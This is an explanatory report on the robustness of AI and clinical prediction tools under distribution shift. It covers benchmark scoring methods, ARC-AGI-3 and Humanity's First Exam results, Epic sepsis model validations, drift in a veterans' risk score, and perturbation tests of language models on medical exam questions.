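OpenAI's announcement of this work compared two of its models from 2025 on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer earned one point and each mistake lost one, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. The second ranking is surely more useful to a doctor or lawyer who may act on the answer.

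### What an ordinary score is still good for

Ordinary test scores still give a buyer a reasonable basis for choosing between two models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image classifiers on their usual test sets and on shifted ones, such as satellite photographs from later years and animal photographs from cameras in other places. On most of these shifts, the models that did better on the usual test also did better after the shift, and the relation was close to linear once the researchers put accuracy on a suitable scale.

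Most models still lost accuracy under the shifts. The relation between scores on familiar and shifted data helps predict which model will do better, but it is much less useful for judging whether the better one is good enough. The relation was also weak on some datasets. In one, a set of lymph node tissue slides from different hospitals, models with similar scores on familiar hospitals performed very differently on a new one.

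Broad training is the other good reason for optimism. In 2021, OpenAI trained a model called CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP and an older network both got 76% correct on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but on sketches of the same objects CLIP got 60% and the older network 25%. The older network had learned only from ImageNet's photographs, so sketches were new to it, while CLIP had probably seen many drawings. In covariate shift terms, broad training raises p(x) for many inputs where it would otherwise be close to zero. Language models have gained from this on a much larger scale. Broad training doesn't help with changes too recent to be in the training data, such as last month's amendment, or with facts that nobody has written down.

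### Test designs that look for trouble

Splitting the data by site or time is the simplest improvement on a random split. Developers train on some hospitals and test on another, as Zhang and Li did, or train on records before a certain date and test on later ones. A shortcut that works only at the training hospitals then lowers the score. Seegmiller and Preum compared models over time and found that they did worse as the gap between training and test data grew. But a split by site covers only the differences among the available sites. If every hospital sends asthma patients to intensive care, the asthma rule won't lower the score.

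A perturbation test catches some of the errors that a split misses. The tester changes one thing in a question and checks whether the answer changes only when it should. Reversing the order of the options should not change the answer to a science question. Moving a tenancy's start date from before an amendment to after it should change the legal answer, and a system that gives the same reply both times has probably matched the question to a familiar one. Researchers now run these tests on medical and legal questions. Someone has to know the right answer to the altered question, so the test is hard to run in fields where experts disagree.

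Language models can give different answers to the same question, so evaluators can repeat each question several times. If a model is right with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one right answer in k tries, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k answers are right, written pass^k, is p^k. When p is 90% and k is 4, pass@k is 99.99% and pass^k is 66%. Pass@k suits a mathematician who can check each attempt and keep the one that works, but a nurse who acts on whatever the system displays needs pass^k.

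The remaining design is to write tasks that no training data could contain and keep them secret. This guards against leaks for as long as the tasks stay new to developers, which may not be long. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, for example, need no special training, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) confirms that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly contest on its hidden puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

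### Humanity's First Exam

When a model passes a hard exam, it doesn't follow that it can handle easier tasks, judging by *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026). People tend to assume that it does, because the same assumption is usually right about humans. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* ranked 18 Vietnamese school exams by students' average mark and by the marks of several models, and the two rankings were practically unrelated. None of the correlations for five leading commercial models was above 0.22, and some were negative. On the exam that students found hardest, mathematics in 2025, the students averaged 4.78 out of 10 and one model scored a perfect 10.

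*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on easy questions and requires consistency. The Google team began with widely shared examples of silly mistakes by AI models, sorted them into narrow skills such as counting objects or naming colours, and wrote new questions for each skill. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

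The final exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 questions with images and 228 with text only, and notes that 432 are secret. Under the strict measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The model cannot use web search or code.

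Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they reached 100% on the lenient measure but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. Faisal (2026) lists individual results in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on one try and 92.4% on the strict measure. On the strict measure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

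If each of Astra's answers had the same independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, Astra would get 16 out of 16 in only about 70% of families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families that it repeatedly gets wrong. Such errors are easier to manage than random ones because testers can find a weak spot and warn users about it.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of all the wrong answers: 31% are errors about position, direction or path in an image, and 23% are miscounts. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. These weaknesses matter more to a radiologist than to a lawyer, but counting mugs is different enough from reading a scan that the percentages should not be assumed to apply to radiology.

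The exam also makes the models look worse than they are in everyday use, because the team kept an original question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 had got it wrong at least once. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, less than the best models did, and the rule of 16 would presumably lower their scores as well. The exam does show how much the same model's score differs between the two scoring methods. A hospital that reads "97%" in a brochure should find out which method produced it.

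### ARC-AGI-3

Testing a system on close variants of easy questions reveals little about how it will handle situations with no precedent. The most ambitious test of such situations so far is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, a collection of small games that come without instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted moves, but no list of objects, rules or stated goal. The player has to try things, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning and then plan. The games use no language and need no outside knowledge.

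The score depends on efficiency as well as success. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who finished it. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game in no more moves than the baseline. People can solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the best models scored under 1%.

Later developments came very quickly. The table takes its March and July results from Zeng and colleagues, its September results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the results known by early December from Faisal. All the scores are for games that the foundation does not publish.

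| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two setups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the developer's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared 99.9% with 7.8% as if both came from the same test. The fair comparison for July to September is 7.8% with 62.7%, which is still a very large rise in two months.

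Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, 34 points more than it scored in the standard setup with reasoning at maximum. Zeng and colleagues had found a similar effect in July. They had models write each game's rules as a small program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the published games rose from 13% to 95% with no change to the model, though part of the gain came from rerunning low-scoring games and keeping the better result. A law firm or hospital likewise buys a model with software built around it, and a score the model got with different software may be far from what its staff will get.

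Current models can clearly deal with novelty in one important sense. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of game levels, and it took notes on the objects, controls and rules in a shorthand it had made up. This refutes the old objection that these systems only repeat what they have read. But even ARC Prize says that the games, with their fixed rules and definite goals, do not represent the complexity of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) was also impressed, but he called the robustness of the ability the key open question and expected many problems on open-ended tasks.

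Professional cases differ from the ARC-AGI-3 games in three ways. A player can make a wrong move without harm and see its effect at once, but a doctor can't try four drugs on a patient to find out what they do, and a lawyer may wait two years for a court to decide whether the advice was right. The games also contain everything needed to solve them, whereas the case of the patient on the new cancer drug is hard because the relevant evidence may be missing from the record or may not exist. Finally, everyone who plays the games can tell that the situation is new, but the tenancy question looks like any other in the month after an amendment.

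Even the ranking of models depends on the kind of robustness tested. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the games in the standard setup, 81% to 70%, but well behind it on the strict measure of Humanity's First Exam, 74% to 92%. Skill at exploring an unknown world is evidently different from steadiness on easy questions, and neither score measures how a model would do on next year's patients.

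## What happens to hospital prediction tools when patients and practice change?

Hospital prediction tools provide the best evidence on how decision-support systems perform on later patients, because hospitals record both the prediction and the outcome. The most closely studied tool is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's records software. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

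Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis prediction model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an external validation, which is a test on patients from a place that played no part in building the tool. It covers 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since it flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

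### Doctors' suspicions in the data

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the gap on Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to a hospital, though he did not think its analysis was wrong. The difference in definitions amounts to a concept shift present from the first day, because the same patient could count as a sepsis case in Epic's data but not on the ward, or the reverse.

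The date of onset matters because once a doctor suspects sepsis, they order a blood culture and then antibiotics, and the model's next score can reflect those orders. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 Michigan patients that measured how much this helped the model. The AUROC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, hardly better than guessing, with only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

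The Epic sepsis model had learned a shortcut, much like the X-ray networks that recognised the hospital. It worked best on patients whose doctors no longer needed its warning. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

### A different mix of patients

The model's accuracy also varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found an average AUROC of 0.65, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports individual results from 0.47 to 0.83. Kelly Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more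 sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A fever or an abnormal blood count often has another cause in such patients, so the same measurements are presumably weaker evidence of sepsis. This is largely covariate shift, because these hospitals have more of the patients whom the model ranks badly.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, a more flexible one that each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. The AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.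 The new version therefore seems to have largely fixed the old one's worst fault.

The four sites still differed a lot. In the table, the alert level is the score at which the model detects 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Alert level | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
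| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would detect far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth has the best ranking of patients (the highest AUROC), but its alerts are correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth.

Wong, Currey and colleagues think the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is harder to predict. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, a referral centre with more complicated patients.

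The percentages in the last column are generous because they count an alert as correct if sepsis begins at any later point in the stay. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. The researchers had to exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own records, so the results don't cover hospitals that skip that step. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

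### A new disease

COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in many hospitals within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the first Epic model's alerts as the disease arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

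The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the model was not necessarily failing. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a good model would have flagged a larger share of them. COVID-19 can also cause sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, identified sepsis in 28% of hospital stays with a positive COVID-19 test at five Massachusetts hospitals. An alert could therefore correctly identify sepsis and still prompt the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

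Shappell and colleagues report that the death rate from COVID-19 sepsis fell from 33% to 15% between early 2020 and late 2022, while the rate for presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 15%. By late 2022, a tool trained on the first wave could have overstated COVID-19 sepsis patients' risk of death by a factor of two. This was concept shift to the extent that patients with the same measurements had become more likely to survive. If later patients were also less ill on arrival, there was covariate shift as well.

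### Fewer bad outcomes among veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score to estimate the chance that each of more than five million veterans will go into hospital or die within 90 days. The estimates are converted into percentiles, and veterans at or above the 90th count as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the original formula, based on records from 2016, to each year up to 2020 and compared the scores with what happened next.

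The tool's performance showed no significant decline between 2016 and 2018. During the pandemic, its AUROC remained stable, but its flags became less reliable. Of the veterans flagged in 2016, 18.3% were hospitalized or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those flagged in 2020. The false positive rate, the share of veterans with neither outcome whom the tool flagged, rose only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but in a population this large that meant about 18,000 more false positives.

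A drop in hospital admissions and deaths accounts for almost all of the fall from 18% to 14%. The share of veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.76% in 2016 to 2.97% in 2020, but the percentile cut-off still flagged a tenth of all veterans, however healthy they were. In 2016 the tool flagged about 48% of those cases, which is 1.82 correct flags per 100 veterans, or 18% of the ten it flagged. The same 48% of the 2020 cases would be 1.44 correct flags, or 14%. Kolla and colleagues also found changes in 19 of the tool's inputs, many related to how veterans used healthcare. But rebuilding the formula without the inputs they suspected did not make the decline any smaller, which fits this explanation.

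A rarer outcome suggests label shift, but some concept shift is likely too. If veterans who were as ill as earlier patients avoided hospital in 2020 because of the virus, the same record led to a different outcome than before. Kolla and colleagues did not measure such changes.

The decline also affected a measure of the quality of care. Several Veterans Affairs offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. An administrator would have seen almost no change in the researchers' version of this measure, which was 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020. But among the high-risk veterans who had a visit, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Kolla and colleagues call this share a false positive rate too, but it isn't comparable with the 8.8% above because it is a share of the flagged veterans. It also doesn't show that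 69% of the visits were wasted, because a person with advanced cancer may need palliative care and live for another year, and the care itself may keep some people out of hospital.

### Longer records and changed codes

The strongest evidence of stability comes from two German hospitals, a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) used 189,775 cases from the first and 180,976 from the second. For each hospital, researchers at the software company Dedalus and their colleagues trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury on data from earlier years, then tested them on each later year up to 2021. No AUROC changed significantly, even during the pandemic. For sepsis, the AUROC went from 0.963 in 2018 to 0.956 in 2021 at the community hospital, and from 0.974 in 2019 to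 0.984 in 2021 at the heart centre. These figures are high partly because the models used each patient's record from the end of the stay, when prediction is easier, but they did so in every year.

Alerts were less stable. At the community hospital, the share of patients who triggered the sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at about 1.7%. Even if the model had detected every case of sepsis, at most 14% of its alerts could have been correct in 2018 and fewer than 10% in 2021. The rise began before COVID-19, and the researchers link it to a gradual increase in the number of observations in each record. They found no surge during the pandemic, but yearly averages could hide one that lasted only a few weeks, like the one in the US hospitals.

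The calibration of the sepsis and delirium models also shifted, but the calibration of the kidney-injury models did not. The researchers suspect that coding explains the difference. They identified kidney injury from laboratory values using standard clinical criteria, but took sepsis and delirium diagnoses from discharge codes, which change with hospital policy. Recorded delirium had already risen once at the heart centre, when staff made an effort to recognise it, so the researchers discarded the centre's data from before 2017.

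They conclude that the models remained as useful as before. Their measure, net benefit, is

TP/N − (FP/N) · t/(1 − t)

where TP is the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false ones, N the number of patients and t the risk at which a clinician would act. The community hospital's sepsis alert was set at a risk of 2.67%, which makes one detected case worth about 36 false alarms. By that standard, 53 extra false alerts per 1,000 patients do as much harm as missing 1.5 cases, a loss too small to detect easily. A nurse who has to respond to every alert might weigh them differently.

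### How common and how large are declines?

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports on four prediction tools used in one healthcare organisation. All four got worse over 18 to 24 months, although nobody had altered them. After the first six months of use, AUROC was 0.02 to 0.07 lower than in the tests before deployment.

Calibration declined sooner than AUROC. Kopanitsa measured it with the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly and lower when a tool exaggerates the differences between patients. In the first six months, the slope for the organisation's sepsis tool fell from 0.99 to 0.86, while AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, so a hospital that checked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. Later the slope averaged 0.69 and the AUROC 0.75.

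Calibration tended to worsen when more inputs were missing or late, for example because a blood test was still pending when the tool calculated its score. Changes in patient demographics were only weakly related to calibration. But a single organisation's patients may not change much in two years, so this finding doesn't contradict the evidence that patient mix matters when a tool moves to another hospital.

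Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of hospital tools whose performance declines. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time, but the combinations came from several fields, and the article warns against reading the figure as a rate for pathology tools. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025) reports that the performance of five cardiac surgery risk models declined on British data from 2012 to 2019, while other clinical models remained effective for more than a year.

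How much performance a tool loses when it moves to new hospitals also varies. Epic's model of unplanned readmissions had an average AUROC of 0.70 in the systematic review, compared with Epic's own figure of 0.73, so the sepsis model's much larger drop is not typical even of the same company's tools. Most tools are never tested at new hospitals. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of research on healthcare AI, found external or multicentre validation in only 5.5% of the records it examined.

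### When a prediction changes the outcome

A tool's measured accuracy can also fall because the tool is helping patients. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without extra treatment, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, and so would 18 of the other 900. Doctors treat the flagged patients early, which prevents some of the 40 from deteriorating. When the hospital compares the predictions with what happened, it counts those patients as false alarms.

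| | No extra treatment | Treatment saves 20 | Treatment saves 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Share of alerts that look correct | 40% | 20% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 53% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

In the last column, flagged patients deteriorate no more often than anyone else, so the model appears to do no better than chance. An auditor with only these figures might switch it off, and the next 38 patients would go without early treatment. Retraining the model on the new records could be just as dangerous, because it would learn that the warning signs are harmless, much as the pneumonia model learned that asthma was protective. The tool itself causes this concept shift, in which patients with the same measurements do better than they did in the training data. Doctors need to know the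 risk without treatment, which the new records can't show because they contain only outcomes with treatment.

Real effects are probably smaller than those in the table. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. An effect of that size would noticeably distort the figures but wouldn't make a good model look useless.

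Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the study of Epic's second version, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, so a flagged patient with organ failure from another cause could meet the definition when a similar patient without an alert would not. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They think the effect was limited, because recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

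This kind of feedback may also explain part of the decline Kopanitsa measured. The calibration slope fell by 0.30 for each of the two tools that gave ward staff a list or an alert to act on, and by 0.17 and 0.14 for the other two. But the first two tools also relied on vital signs and laboratory results that often arrived late, so the comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of late data. A hospital could separate them by calculating some patients' scores without showing the scores to staff. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the Epic model this way, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

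## How do language models handle unfamiliar patients?

A hospital can check a sepsis score against what later happened to the patient, but researchers have rarely checked language models this way. Suhana Bedi and colleagues reviewed 519 evaluations of these models in healthcare, published up to early 2024, and found that only 5% used data from real patient care (cited in Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*). The others used prepared material such as exam questions. Much of the evidence on unfamiliar patients therefore comes from researchers who test the models on altered versions of such questions or on written cases revealed in stages.

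### Taking away the right answer

MedQA is a standard collection of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. One question describes a three-week-old boy whose left forefoot turns inwards but straightens when the doctor tickles the outer edge of the foot. The right next step is reassurance, because the condition usually corrects itself. The other options are a brace and two operations. If an examiner replaces "reassurance" with "None of the other answers", a student who understands the condition should reject all three treatments and pick the new option.

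Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made this change to 100 MedQA questions. A clinician checked every altered question and kept the 68 in which the new option was clearly correct. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, then answered both versions of each.

| Model | Type | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
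|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Standard | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Standard | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Standard | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models, which their developers trained to work through a problem at length before answering, lost 12.5 points on average, while the other four lost an average of 34. Every model was told to reason step by step, so the instruction alone evidently doesn't make a standard model as resilient. The individual figures are imprecise because there were only 68 questions. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1, for example, runs from 3 to 19 points. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and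 are just matching patterns, study finds* noted at the time that stronger reasoning models such as GPT-5 might do better.

### Reasoning, or an odd format?

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions of a question need the same clinical reasoning, so a model that was reasoning would score the same on both. They read the drop as a sign of pattern matching. But exam questions nearly always include the right answer, so a model could work out that the baby needs no treatment, fail to find that among the options, and choose the brace as the least bad one.

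A larger study helps to separate the two explanations. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, gave 11 models the same questions in several formats, including one with no options at all. A model that can only recognise a familiar answer should do badly when it has to produce the answer itself. These are the results for four of the models on 1,259 MedQA questions:

| Model | Usual options | Right option replaced by "None" | No options |
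|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4% | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 58.1% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 41.7% | 83.1% |

Llama 3.3 lost 38 and 41 points in the two studies, yet it did as well with no options as with the usual ones. It could usually produce the right answer but still failed to reject a list of wrong ones. This suggests that the format, rather than missing medical knowledge, was the main cause of the drop. The marking of the open answers may have been slightly generous, since other language models graded them and accepted valid alternatives. Some of the altered questions may also have been unfair. Bedi's clinician rejected almost a third of them, and if a similar share of the 1,259 had a second defensible option, that would explain part of the loss.

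Some evidence also points to pattern matching. Cocchieri and colleagues hid the MedQA questions and showed GPT-5-mini only the options, telling it to recall the answer or guess. It got 44% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested GPT-5 on questions that depend on an image, with the image removed. GPT-5 still chose the right option 38% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 20%, the rate of pure guessing, when irrelevant options replaced all the wrong ones, so it had been getting clues from the original wrong options.

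Even if the drop is mostly due to format, it matters in a hospital. A doctor who asks whether a rash is measles, rubella or scarlet fever has given the model a closed list, and the patient may have something else. The case then has a novel answer, like an infection outside MYCIN's 120 organisms, but here the user set the limit, and the model could name a disease that isn't on the list.

Newer models still have the problem, at least when they answer immediately. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, repeated the swap on 2,382 clinical questions with 23 models and model versions, many of them open models from 2026. All of them had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23. Gemma 4 31B went from 82% to 66% and Qwen3.8-27B from 79% to 68%.

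*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) includes models from the GPT-6 generation, but not its flagship, Astra. It added "None of the above" to the listed diagnoses in all 70 cases, and this was the correct answer in 18. GPT-6 Sol with reasoning switched off chose it in none of those 18 cases, and GPT-6 Luna chose it in four. They almost never chose it wrongly in the other 52 cases (Sol did once), so they were far too reluctant to use it. Eighteen cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they are enough to show that a new generation does not fix the problem by itself.

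The amount of reasoning seems to matter more than the label "reasoning model". GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are both reasoning models, but Cocchieri and colleagues set them to low effort to save money, and their scores fell by 22 and 33 points. A hospital that chooses the fast, cheap setting could lose much of the resilience that DeepSeek-R1 showed.

### The same question in seven formats

Cocchieri and colleagues built ReMedQA mainly to measure consistency. Each question appears in seven formats: the usual one, the one with "None", the one without options, and four with smaller changes, such as Roman numerals instead of letters or an instruction to pick the three wrong answers. The patient description stays the same, so the test doesn't measure how a model responds when two doctors describe one patient in different words.

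On three collections of questions, GPT-5-mini averaged 84% across seven formats but answered only 58% of the questions correctly in all seven. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 82% and answered 46% correctly in all seven. The second measure is strict because one wrong answer in seven counts as failure, and the "None" format caused many of the wrong answers. Without that format, GPT-5-mini answered 72% of the questions correctly in every format, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 68%.

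The study included three small models that developers had trained further on medical text, alongside the general models they came from. All three medical models were more consistently right than their general counterparts without the "None" format, but two of the three were less consistently right with it. MedGemma 4B, for example, fell from 25% to 3% when the format was used, while the general Gemma 3 4B fell from 21% to 6%. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may lead a model to treat one of the available answers as right even when none is. If so, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on exam-style questions could make it less accurate for unfamiliar patients.

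Consistent answers are also of little use if they are wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) varied the prompts given to several small models. Gemma 2 was the most consistent but the least accurate, with 33% to 43.5% of its answers correct.

### The start of a case

Exam questions supply all the relevant facts at once, but a real patient arrives with a complaint, and the doctor must list the possible causes (a differential diagnosis) and choose tests to narrow them down. This process is riskiest for unusual patients, because the doctor may never test for a disease that isn't on the list.

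In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models ranged from Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 to GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models received each case in stages and answered questions about the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis and treatment. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, all the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once they had the full information, but they often failed more than 80% of the time on the differential diagnosis.

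The 80% failure rate sounds worse than it is, because the questions ask the model to select every option that applies, and an answer fails unless it includes all the correct options and no wrong ones. A model that judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85^10 ≈ 0.20), and so fail 80% of the time. Questions with a single right answer are much easier to pass under this rule. Rao and colleagues also report the average proportion correct, which was between 81% and 90% across all question types together. Their statistical model of accuracy puts the differential diagnosis about 21 points below the final diagnosis, which is a substantial gap but far smaller than the difference between success and near-total failure.

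The study's combined score is also easy to misread. Rao and colleagues plot accuracy on five types of question as a five-sided shape and use its area as the score. The best models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, scored 0.78. Because the area grows with the square of accuracy, a model that got 88% on every type of question would score only about 0.77.

The study probably understated the models' abilities by turning off optional reasoning settings and web search, both of which a hospital could use. It may also have overstated them in two ways. The cases are publicly available, so the models may have seen them in training. And a model that drew up a bad list of possible diagnoses still received the right test results at the next stage, whereas on a ward it might have ordered the wrong tests and never seen the decisive result. Rao and colleagues write that doctors keep several possibilities open while models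 settle on one too early, but their study included no doctors, so this comparison is an interpretation rather than a finding.

Accuracy on unusual cases also depends on how much information the model has. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* tested models on 104 cases with rare diseases or atypical symptoms. The best models named the right disease in 40% to 42% of cases from the history and physical examination alone, and in 54% to 56% when they also had basic laboratory results and scans. Those models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date.

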